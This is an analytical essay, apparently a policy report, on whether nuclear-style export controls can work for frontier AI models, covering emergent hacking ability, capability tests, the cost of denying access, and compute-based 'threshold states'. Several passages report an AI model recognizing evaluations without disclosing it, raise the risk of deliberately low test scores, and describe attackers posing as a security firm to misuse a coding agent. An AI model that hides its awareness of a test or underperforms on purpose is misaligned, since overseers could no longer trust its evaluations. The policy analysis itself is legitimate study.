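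Control lists are poorly suited to capabilities that appear without being designed. Officials can list a dangerous ability, as China's draft catalogue does with AI that writes malicious code, but they cannot tie it to a measurable feature of the model, as 600 hertz is tied to enrichment centrifuges. Export law also relies on companies to classify their own products, and a developer may not know that its model has the ability.

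### Sudden jumps and the way tests are scored

Researchers call such abilities emergent, a word that covers three separate claims: that they appear suddenly as models grow, that nobody can foresee what kinds will appear, and that they arise as side effects of general skill.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) provides the best-known evidence for sudden jumps in capability. It lists dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

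*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p*^*L*. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of five-digit answers that are fully correct goes from 3 percent to 17 to 59. On a short test, 3 percent is easy to mistake for zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic jumps became smooth curves. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods.

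For a government, though, the harsh scoring is often the right one, because a ten-step break-in fails if any step fails. If the chance of success at each step rises from 70 to 95 percent, the chance of completing the attack rises from 3 to 60 percent. Attackers then have an ability they lacked before, even though the underlying skills did not improve suddenly. The reply does offer hope of a warning, because someone who measured the individual steps could have seen the change coming.

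That hope has been only partly fulfilled. In 2023 OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict. Forecasters now mostly combine many benchmarks into one index and extend the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview does this with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It finds that the company's models had begun to improve between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. The estimate is uncertain partly because too few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest model. A regulator also needs to know about a particular ability, which an index of general ability does not measure.

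### How Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack

An attacker breaking into a computer first finds a vulnerability (a flaw in its software) and then writes an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner would not allow). Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favored attackers, such as advanced exploitation. By February 2026 its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The model was still very poor at exploiting them.

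Mythos Preview followed in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. The paper reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. The abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at repairing software.

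Anthropic's account of the exploit-writing ability as "unplanned" is plausible, though only Anthropic knows what went into the training, and it benefits from seeming to have built something remarkable. Writing an exploit is a hard programming problem with a clear test of success, and models had been getting better at hard programming problems of every kind. But "unplanned" may be too strong, because the company had trained an earlier model to find flaws, which is a related skill.

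In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 3 to 13 months. A government that had extended the trend would not have expected this level of skill until around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

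Epoch was less sure how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 organizations reported 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered its partners and others up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantages were mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were severe.

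Commentators disagree about whether this was a jump. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time that had passed, but thinks that hacking ability had reached a dangerous level. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in general capability in two months. Both readings are consistent with hacking skill having risen along with the model's other capabilities.

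Mythos Preview provides almost no evidence that the kinds of abilities AI models develop are unforeseeable. Anthropic had tracked its models' hacking skills for several years, as had outside testers. People misjudged how good the next model would be and how soon.

A control list fails even if only the claim about side effects is true. If skill at programming and reasoning brings hacking ability with it, no entry on the list can restrict one without restricting the other, even if hacking ability grows smoothly and is widely expected. Sudden jumps would also give officials less warning, and officials could not list kinds of ability they had not foreseen. The regulator's main problem therefore remains even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right about scoring.

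### Removing attack material from training

A developer might still prevent the side effect by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data, and a government could make that a condition of release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Leaving the material out lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

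Removing the material therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot did this across hundreds of fields and reports improvement in all of them. Most of the new hacking skill probably came from this general training, as in the pattern Anthropic describes, even though Moonshot was trying to prevent it.

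The result can also be read somewhat more favorably to Moonshot. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which is a significant loss on a test where the model had scored near the maximum. And because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, the new model's weights presumably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks. A developer that filtered its data from the beginning might achieve more. But anyone who downloads the weights can still train the model on attack material.

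Filtering training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because help with a pathogen depends more on particular facts, which a developer can leave out, while hacking depends more on programming skill, which customers pay for. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained without text on biological threats resisted relearning the subject through 300 million tokens of further training on it.

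### Abilities that grow after export

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how much a model can improve after its release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and tests that summer put it well behind American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Three months later, further training had raised the hacking score from 33 percent to 81. Anyone else with the weights, enough chips and a competent team could have attempted the same, so an official's classification of Kimi K3 by its capabilities in July could have become outdated.

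Control lists can cover upgrades to ordinary equipment. Some frequency changers stay below 600 hertz only because their software limits them, so American regulations separately control software written to remove the limit. Upgrading an AI model requires no such distinctive product, because the buyer uses ordinary training methods and data, much of it freely available.

Extra computation at run time can also greatly increase what a model can do. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software. With one attempt and a budget of $2 per flaw, it reproduced 28.9 percent. With thirty attempts, which cost about $45, it reproduced 66.7 percent. In the same programs, it found new flaws in 5 percent of projects with one attempt and in more than 33 percent, over six times as many, with thirty. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent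 chance of success, thirty attempts would find new flaws in 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79 percent of projects, so some projects were beyond the model however often it tried.

The software a model runs in also affects what it can do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part of the browser with 21 of them. No other model did so using the benchmark's standard software, but one succeeded with two flaws when it ran inside a company's proprietary software, which guided its work.

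### Controls triggered by tests

Neither a model's size nor its training compute reveals what it can do, so a government could base controls on tests. For example, a model might need a license if it could turn one in ten known browser flaws into working exploits. Such a rule would cover a small, specialized, dangerous model but not a huge, mediocre one.

The law already makes some use of capability tests. The EU's AI Act bases systemic risk on a model's "high-impact capabilities", which officials are to judge with technical tools and benchmarks, and treats training compute only as grounds for presuming them. China's draft catalogue also includes capability tests of agents' planning and teamwork.

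AI companies have more experience with such triggers than governments do. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk sets a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the company said it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed this threshold, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. It also has a higher threshold for novel weapons, and acknowledged that, read very literally, many models already give significant help because they make their users more productive. A company can revise such wording if it causes problems, but an exporter facing criminal penalties would need to know how much help is significant, and compared with what. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, and a law that used a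 later baseline would restrict fewer models.

The same policy shows how a list of dangerous abilities can omit an important one. Its thresholds for Mythos Preview concerned chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research. Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its hacking ability, and according to the system card, the policy did not require the restriction.

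The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical held for a forbidden purpose, even if the treaty does not list it, so it covered the Novichok nerve agents before members added them to its lists in 2019. A similar rule could forbid the misuse of any AI model, but exporters could not use it to determine which models need a license, because attackers and defenders can use the same file.

Tests also tend to set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails to write an exploit might have succeeded with a better tool or a longer attempt. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, an established hacking benchmark, so its score could not show how far its ability exceeded the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues write that when the model was released, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Harder tests came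 out over the following weeks.

Automated tests are fairly cheap, but trials with people are slow and expensive. To find out how much Mythos Preview could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had experts question it at length and biologists with doctorates attempt the same planning tasks. Because these trials took so long, the company ran them on an earlier version of the model and used automated scores to judge that the final version was similar.

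Officials who classify a model based on early evaluations may be classifying a weaker version than the one in use. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI explains that some of the first evaluations had used an early internal version, about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had been using the much stronger version since April 7.

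A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, the successor released in June, Anthropic reports that the model fairly often recognized that it was being evaluated and did not always say so in its written reasoning. Volkswagen evaded emissions rules with software that detected test conditions and cut its diesel cars' pollution only then. A model can recognize a test without cheating on it, and this recognition probably distorts tests of good conduct more than tests of skill. But if a low score exempts a model from export control, its developer has a reason to produce one, and an examiner would have to rule out a deliberately low score.

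Testing also comes late. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior appeared only after this internal release, during monitored use. The public announcement came six weeks after the internal release. During those weeks, a thief could have copied the weights, and under the deemed-export rule any foreign employee with direct access to them might already have received an export.

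A workable rule could therefore use training compute, which is known in advance, to decide which developers must protect their weights and submit to testing. The threshold would be lower for specialized biological models. The test results would then determine what developers may export or publish. Testing at intervals during training would give earlier notice of unplanned abilities.

That works best for a hosted model, because the developer can test it again and withdraw it. An examiner has only one chance to test a model before an open release, and has to judge what other people could turn the model into. To discover in July how well Kimi K3 could learn to hack, an examiner would have had to do the same three months of training that Moonshot did next.

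## Civilian benefit as a cost of denying access

A model's hacking skill seems to come with general programming skill, so a government that withholds the model from hackers also withholds it from programmers, and nearly everyone who loses access is harmless. The nuclear regime faced a milder form of this problem, since reactors and bombs use the same materials and some of the same plants.

### The bargain over peaceful nuclear technology

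In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The NPT later turned the offer into a legal commitment. Article IV, as published in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they respect the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring weapons. It also commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials. In practice, suppliers have sold reactors and fuel to states that accept inspection, and have mostly held back enrichment and reprocessing plants.

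Klyman and Piliero report that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries under which the partner runs imported fuel in ordinary reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium. But most of these agreements only require the partner to get American consent before enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material. Only a few, such as the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, make the partner give up enrichment and reprocessing.

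Most buyers lost little when suppliers withheld those plants. Civilian nuclear technology mainly produces electricity, and it has few customers. About 440 power reactors in some 30 countries generate roughly 9 percent of the world's electricity. Several companies compete to sell enrichment, which makes up about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear power, so a country with one or two reactors would pay more to build its own plant than to buy fuel. Suppliers can sell that fuel fairly safely because uranium enriched to 5 percent cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The main exceptions were research reactors and medical isotope plants that used weapons-grade uranium. These were few enough that an American program begun in 1978 has converted or helped close more than a hundred of them.

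### What nuclear denial cost

India, which never joined the NPT, lost more than most countries. In 2008 its reactors ran at only about half their capacity, largely because India could not import uranium and mined too little of its own. That year the NSG exempted India from its safeguards condition, and by 2012 the reactors were running at about 80 percent. India had about 4.1 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008, so running at 80 percent instead of 50 would have generated roughly 11,000 more gigawatt-hours a year (4.1 × 0.3 × 8,760), a little over 1 percent of India's electricity. This estimate leaves out electricity from the foreign reactors that India could not buy for more than three decades.

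Denying access also gave some countries a reason to build the forbidden plants themselves. In the late 1970s the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. Argentina secretly began building an enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983.

States that follow the rules also object to restrictions. In 2025 the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, which includes most of the treaty's members, called for suppliers to stop restricting nuclear transfers to any member with comprehensive safeguards. If taken literally, that demand would cover enrichment plants. Iran submitted its own paper on the "inalienable right", according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's list, and has long cited that right to defend its enrichment program. Suppliers answer that Article IV does not oblige anyone to sell a particular plant.

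The treaty's wording gives the complaint some support, but the economics give it less, because a state that buys its fuel abroad loses very little electricity. It does become dependent on its suppliers, which matters more when they might cut it off.

### The generality objection

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is too general for nuclear-style controls. By their account, nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them commercial. Denying a country AI therefore deprives it of much more than denying it an enrichment plant does.

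AI also has no counterpart to the line between reactor fuel and bomb material. As Klyman and Piliero put it, a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. One model can tutor a schoolchild, write a company's software and search that software for flaws. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw may ask the model the same question as a thief who wants to exploit it.

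More than a billion people now use AI. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so that figure probably counts everyone who could have used it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That spending reflects how much companies expect to earn from AI, which may be more or less than users gain from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that revenues are lagging.

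The value of open-weight models is harder to measure, because people can use them without paying or registering. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares them to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Nvidia has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells the chips that open models run on, but early critics of open-source software did underestimate how useful it would become.

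### When denial pays

The generality objection shows that denial is expensive, but an expensive policy can still be worthwhile if it prevents a large enough disaster. Withholding a model for a year pays if

*s* × *p* × *H* > *V* + *D* + *E*.

Here *p* is the chance that someone would use the model to cause a catastrophe that year if anyone could get it, *H* is the damage in dollars, and *s* is the share of the risk denial removes. On the other side, *V* is the value civilian users lose, *D* is the value defenders lose, and *E* is the cost of enforcement.

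The table uses illustrative numbers to apply the test to a biological design tool (a model trained on genetic or protein sequences that proposes new ones) and to a general model. In this example, 20,000 researchers would each lose $10,000 a year without the design tool, and 500 million people would each lose $200 a year without the general model. The assumed damage is of the same order as the world's economic losses from Covid-19.

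| Per year | Design tool withheld | General model withheld | General model with dangerous biology blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, *p* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage, *H* | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Share of risk removed, *s* | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **$0.5 billion** | **$3 billion** | **$2 billion** |
| Civilian value lost, *V* | $0.2 billion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
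| Defensive value lost, *D* | $0.05 billion | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Enforcement, *E* | $0.05 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$0.3 billion** | **$106 billion** | **$1 billion** |

On these numbers, withholding is worthwhile for the design tool but not for the general model, even though the general model is ten times as likely to contribute to a catastrophe. Withholding the general model would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 3.5 percent a year, nearly 600 times the break-even chance for the design tool.

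People who disagree about AI controls often disagree about *p* and *H*. If the general model could cause a disaster a hundred times worse than Covid-19, withholding it would prevent an expected $300 billion of harm a year, far more than the civilian benefit lost. The test cannot settle that dispute, because no one can measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened. But under the test, the case for denying a general model depends on a much higher estimate of the danger than the case for denying a narrow one.

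Substitutes reduce both the civilian benefit lost by denying access and the harm prevented. If a government withholds one of several similar models, civilian users and attackers both lose only the difference between that model and the next best. Open-weight models strengthen this effect. If they trail closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, the lag Hedlin cites, withholding a closed model prevents attacks at that level of skill for about half a year. Some of the harm done by withholding it, such as damage to a supplier's reputation, can last much longer.

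When the Commerce Department wrote the diffusion rule in January 2025, it concluded that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish model weights "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department treated that judgment as provisional, and models have become much more capable since.

### The cost of the June shutdown

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 probably prevented little harm. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed available, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. But the order interrupted defensive work. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend important software, had by then identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview,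 so partners who had it could presumably keep working with that weaker model.

Graylin and Rosenwasser consider lost trust the greater harm. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to American policy. Nobody can train a competitive model in a few days, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. Still, companies advertise what they think customers want, and customers had just seen an American model become unavailable on a Friday evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig soon advised companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, to plan for such interruptions and consider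 checking their users' nationality.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreigners locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. They overstate the effect, because the order exempted citizens and permanent residents wherever they were born. Still, losing even a much smaller share of a research team would slow its work.

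In return, the government got a repaired safeguard and a promise of earlier testing, but a request backed by a credible threat might have achieved both without cutting off anyone's access.

### What chip controls cost sellers and allies

The losses to chip sellers are easier to measure in dollars. When the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter. The long-run loss from such a ban is smaller than the sales it blocks, because demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply, so the company could use much of the manufacturing capacity for other customers.

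The 2025 diffusion rule also restricted friendly countries. It put Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the middle tier, which capped their chip purchases, even though all three belong to NATO. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel reports objections from these countries and from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. Turkel argues that export controls should constrain adversaries and leave allies alone. But smugglers and Chinese renters get their chips through third countries, so a rule that exempts every friendly country leaves routes open.

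CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that middle-tier countries would respond by slowly reducing their reliance on the United States. It also identified a perverse incentive for developers in those countries to escape the restriction by publishing their model weights, which the rule exempted. Publication is the worst possible response for a government worried about terrorists, because it makes the model available to everyone.

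A buyer that expects to be cut off may not return when the control is lifted. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after Washington approved limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying it so that demand would go to Chinese chipmakers. Argentina had reacted similarly when it lost its supply of American uranium. China's substitutes remain far behind in quantity and quality, so American sellers have not yet borne the full cost.

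### Dependence on a supplier who can say no

Many countries have turned to Chinese open-weight models partly to avoid depending on Washington. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 raised the question of whether that supply is secure either. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open release, one that would affect governments and companies that want AI under their own control.

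The draft would approve open releases automatically, so the main worry is what Beijing does next. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging three-level policy under which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models for security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

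A country that has downloaded a Chinese model keeps it whatever Beijing decides, so open weights are safer to depend on than a hosted service or a fuel contract. If Beijing cut off new releases, though, the country's model would fall behind. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the cheap equipment Chinese companies once used to build telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The weights are free, but a country still needs chips, software and expertise to use them.

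### Blocking only the dangerous uses

Leaving a model available and blocking only the small part of its use that is dangerous, as in the last column of the table, answers the generality objection with the least loss of civilian benefit. For Fable 5, Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and answers. It set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin if someone finds a way past them. A blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and acknowledges that this hurts the company with customers.

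Filtering requests, like removing material from training data, suits biology better than computer security, because few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, whereas programmers look for flaws in code every day. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. The attackers claimed to be a security firm carrying out authorized tests. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* concludes that nothing in such prompts separates defense from attack. That is too sweeping, because a long series of requests may reveal an attack that a single request does not. Still, the difficulty of telling the two apart explains why filters for hacking either miss attacks or obstruct a lot of legitimate work.

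Filters are no use once a developer publishes the weights, so officials have to decide beforehand whether to allow the release. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that without reliable measurements of dangerous capability, officials will sometimes decide wrongly.

### Vetting the users

If the supplier can't tell from a request whether the user is an attacker, it can check the user's identity. A proper check might have exposed the fake security firm. Identity checks also let real defenders use a model with fewer filters, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos 5.

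Vetting works best for large, established organizations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small hospital may have no security staff to apply for access. The government's first list in June restored Mythos 5 only to American organizations. Foreigners still benefit when an American company repairs software they also use, but those repairs don't extend to the systems they wrote themselves.

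### Chips for Peace

A third reply is to offer countries benefits in return for accepting restrictions. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models its proposal on Eisenhower's speech and the NPT. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group open to most states that accept its rules. Members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI within their borders, to share its benefits with members that would otherwise gain little, and to keep high-risk systems from nonmembers. A central body would set standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Experts from that body and from other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

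The shared benefits could include subsidized use of hosted models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to choose which they get, because many poorer countries think the IAEA's assistance has fallen short of its promises. CNAS (2025) suggested a more limited version, in which the United States offers partners useful AI applications so they feel less need for their own frontier computing power.

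O'Keefe recognizes the risk that a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. India's use of its Canadian reactor is the nuclear precedent. A supplier can reduce this risk by sharing only hosted access, which it can switch off. But that control makes the recipient dependent on the supplier, and after June 2026 few governments will assume that Washington would never cut them off.

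The nuclear field has a partial answer. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tons of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose usual supplier cuts them off for political reasons. An international body could similarly run capable models on its own servers for members in good standing. Someone would have to supply the weights and replace them with better ones every few months, whereas uranium can be stored for decades.

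A group of suppliers may also entrench inequality. Hatz finds this objection in the research on AI controls and notes that critics say the same of the nuclear regime. Resentment of that regime persists. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense think tank, the NPT's latest review conference ended on May 22 without a final statement, and there was little hope of serious dialogue on arms control from the nuclear-armed states. Inequality would matter more with AI. O'Keefe expects the first countries to develop it to take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. Most NPT members gave up a weapon they did not plan to build and could still buy all the reactor fuel they wanted. A country that gave up frontier AI might lose a large part of its future growth, so it could reasonably demand much more in return.

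The suppliers have less to offer than they did when O'Keefe wrote in 2024, because a government can now download a strong Chinese model without making any commitment. Large amounts of computing power are harder to get elsewhere, so chips are probably the strongest part of the bargain, but a country could keep them after leaving the agreement.

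## Threshold states: what it would mean to be close to a dangerous AI

A country that accepted chips under an arrangement like O'Keefe's and then left it would have the means to train a frontier model, even if it had never trained one. The nuclear equivalent is a threshold state, which *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines as a state that could make at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to.

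They distinguish threshold status from two related conditions. A latent state has not planned a weapons option, but other work, such as a civilian energy program, has given it capabilities that would help it build a weapon. A hedging state acquires such capabilities on purpose but holds back for now, and threshold status is the most advanced form of hedging. Breakout time is how long a state would need to build a weapon after deciding to do so. Estimates for Iran usually cover only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and leave out the time needed to build the device.

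Other scholars define latency by equipment alone. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 states that have had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ten of these acquired nuclear weapons, 17 others had a weapons program at some point, and five never had one. The paper also finds that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity are better than energy needs at explaining which states acquired latency. A state's claim that its plant is for civilian energy is therefore weak evidence about its plans.

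### Japan and Iran

Japan has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s and owns about 45 tons of it, most of it stored in Britain and France. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, about as fast as a threshold state. But their definition of a threshold state requires intention as well as ability, and they see little public evidence that Japan is actively planning to develop weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* similarly observes that few people worry about Germany's share in the Urenco enrichment consortium, while many worry about Iran's program.

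Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment enough to keep its breakout time at about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of this material, which contained enough uranium-235 for nine or ten bombs by the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. By then, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at a week or two. In 2024 a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization compared the program to a car whose engine and gearbox were already made.

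Being close to having a nuclear weapon did not protect Iran from attack. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and fought another war against it in 2026, which the US government called Epic Fury. In July 2026, Levite and Dalton listed Iran among the states that had sought nuclear weapons and had so far been stopped. They think the war may convince some governments, including Iran's, that they need an actual weapon, and convince others that approaching the threshold is too risky.

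### How long training would take

The AI counterpart of a threshold state would have chips, electricity, engineers and training data but no frontier model. If it had built its data centers for ordinary cloud services, it would be latent. If it kept chips and a team in reserve in case it later wanted a frontier model, it would be hedging. The time it would need for the main training run is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*),

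where *C* is the training compute, *n* the number of chips, *s* the number of operations each chip can do per second, and *u* the utilization, meaning the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 percent is a realistic utilization. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 such chips takes

10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

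or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. To finish within three to six months, a state would need between 16,000 and 32,000 H100s.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as assumed in the last column of the table, the same capability takes only 10²⁵ operations after about two years.

| H100s | Comparison | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for the same capability two years later |
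|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | Limit for Chinese customers at one data center under the November 2026 rule | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | The cluster in the opening section | 290 days | 29 days |
| 50,000 | Cap for a middle-tier country under the 2025 diffusion rule | 58 days | 6 days |
| 100,000 | A very large data center | 29 days | 3 days |

A state can therefore come within a month of a given capability without buying more chips, whereas an enrichment plant does not speed up by itself. Meanwhile the same state falls further behind the frontier, so an AI breakout time means little unless it specifies a capability. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, then after two years 10,000 H100s would need about 20 years to complete one.

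The formula leaves out most of what makes training difficult. It assumes that the chips are connected in a working cluster with enough power, which for 100,000 H100s is roughly 140 megawatts. It also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. Developers run many experiments before the main run, and if these take three times as much compute as the main run, the 290 days become more than three years. Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta had software that restarted the run quickly, but a less experienced team could lose much more time. The state also would not know in advance whether 10²⁶ operations would produce the ability it wanted.

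The formula can also greatly overstate the time, because a state that obtains a copy of suitable weights does not need to train a model.

### China, a Gulf state and a user of open models

China has already crossed the threshold for any capability that its published models have. It has enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and its best open-weight model trails the best American ones by about three months on public tests. It is therefore more useful to ask how far behind China is and how widely it can run its models than to ask how close it is to having frontier AI, which is like asking how close a nuclear-armed state is to having the bomb.

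The United Arab Emirates is a harder case. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate much of the computing. Even 200 megawatts would power more than 100,000 H100s, enough by the formula for a 10²⁶ training run in under a month. But hosting a chip does not give a state control of it. Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory after 1991, but Moscow kept the launch codes, and Ukraine had given up all the warheads by 1996. A Gulf government that seized a data center would similarly need to take over its software and find engineers to run it, and would probably lose its supply of new chips. The owner would also notice the seizure and could cut the site off from outside services. The greater risk may be that the host extracts a frontier model's weights, which a data center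 has to store to serve the model to customers, and so skips training.

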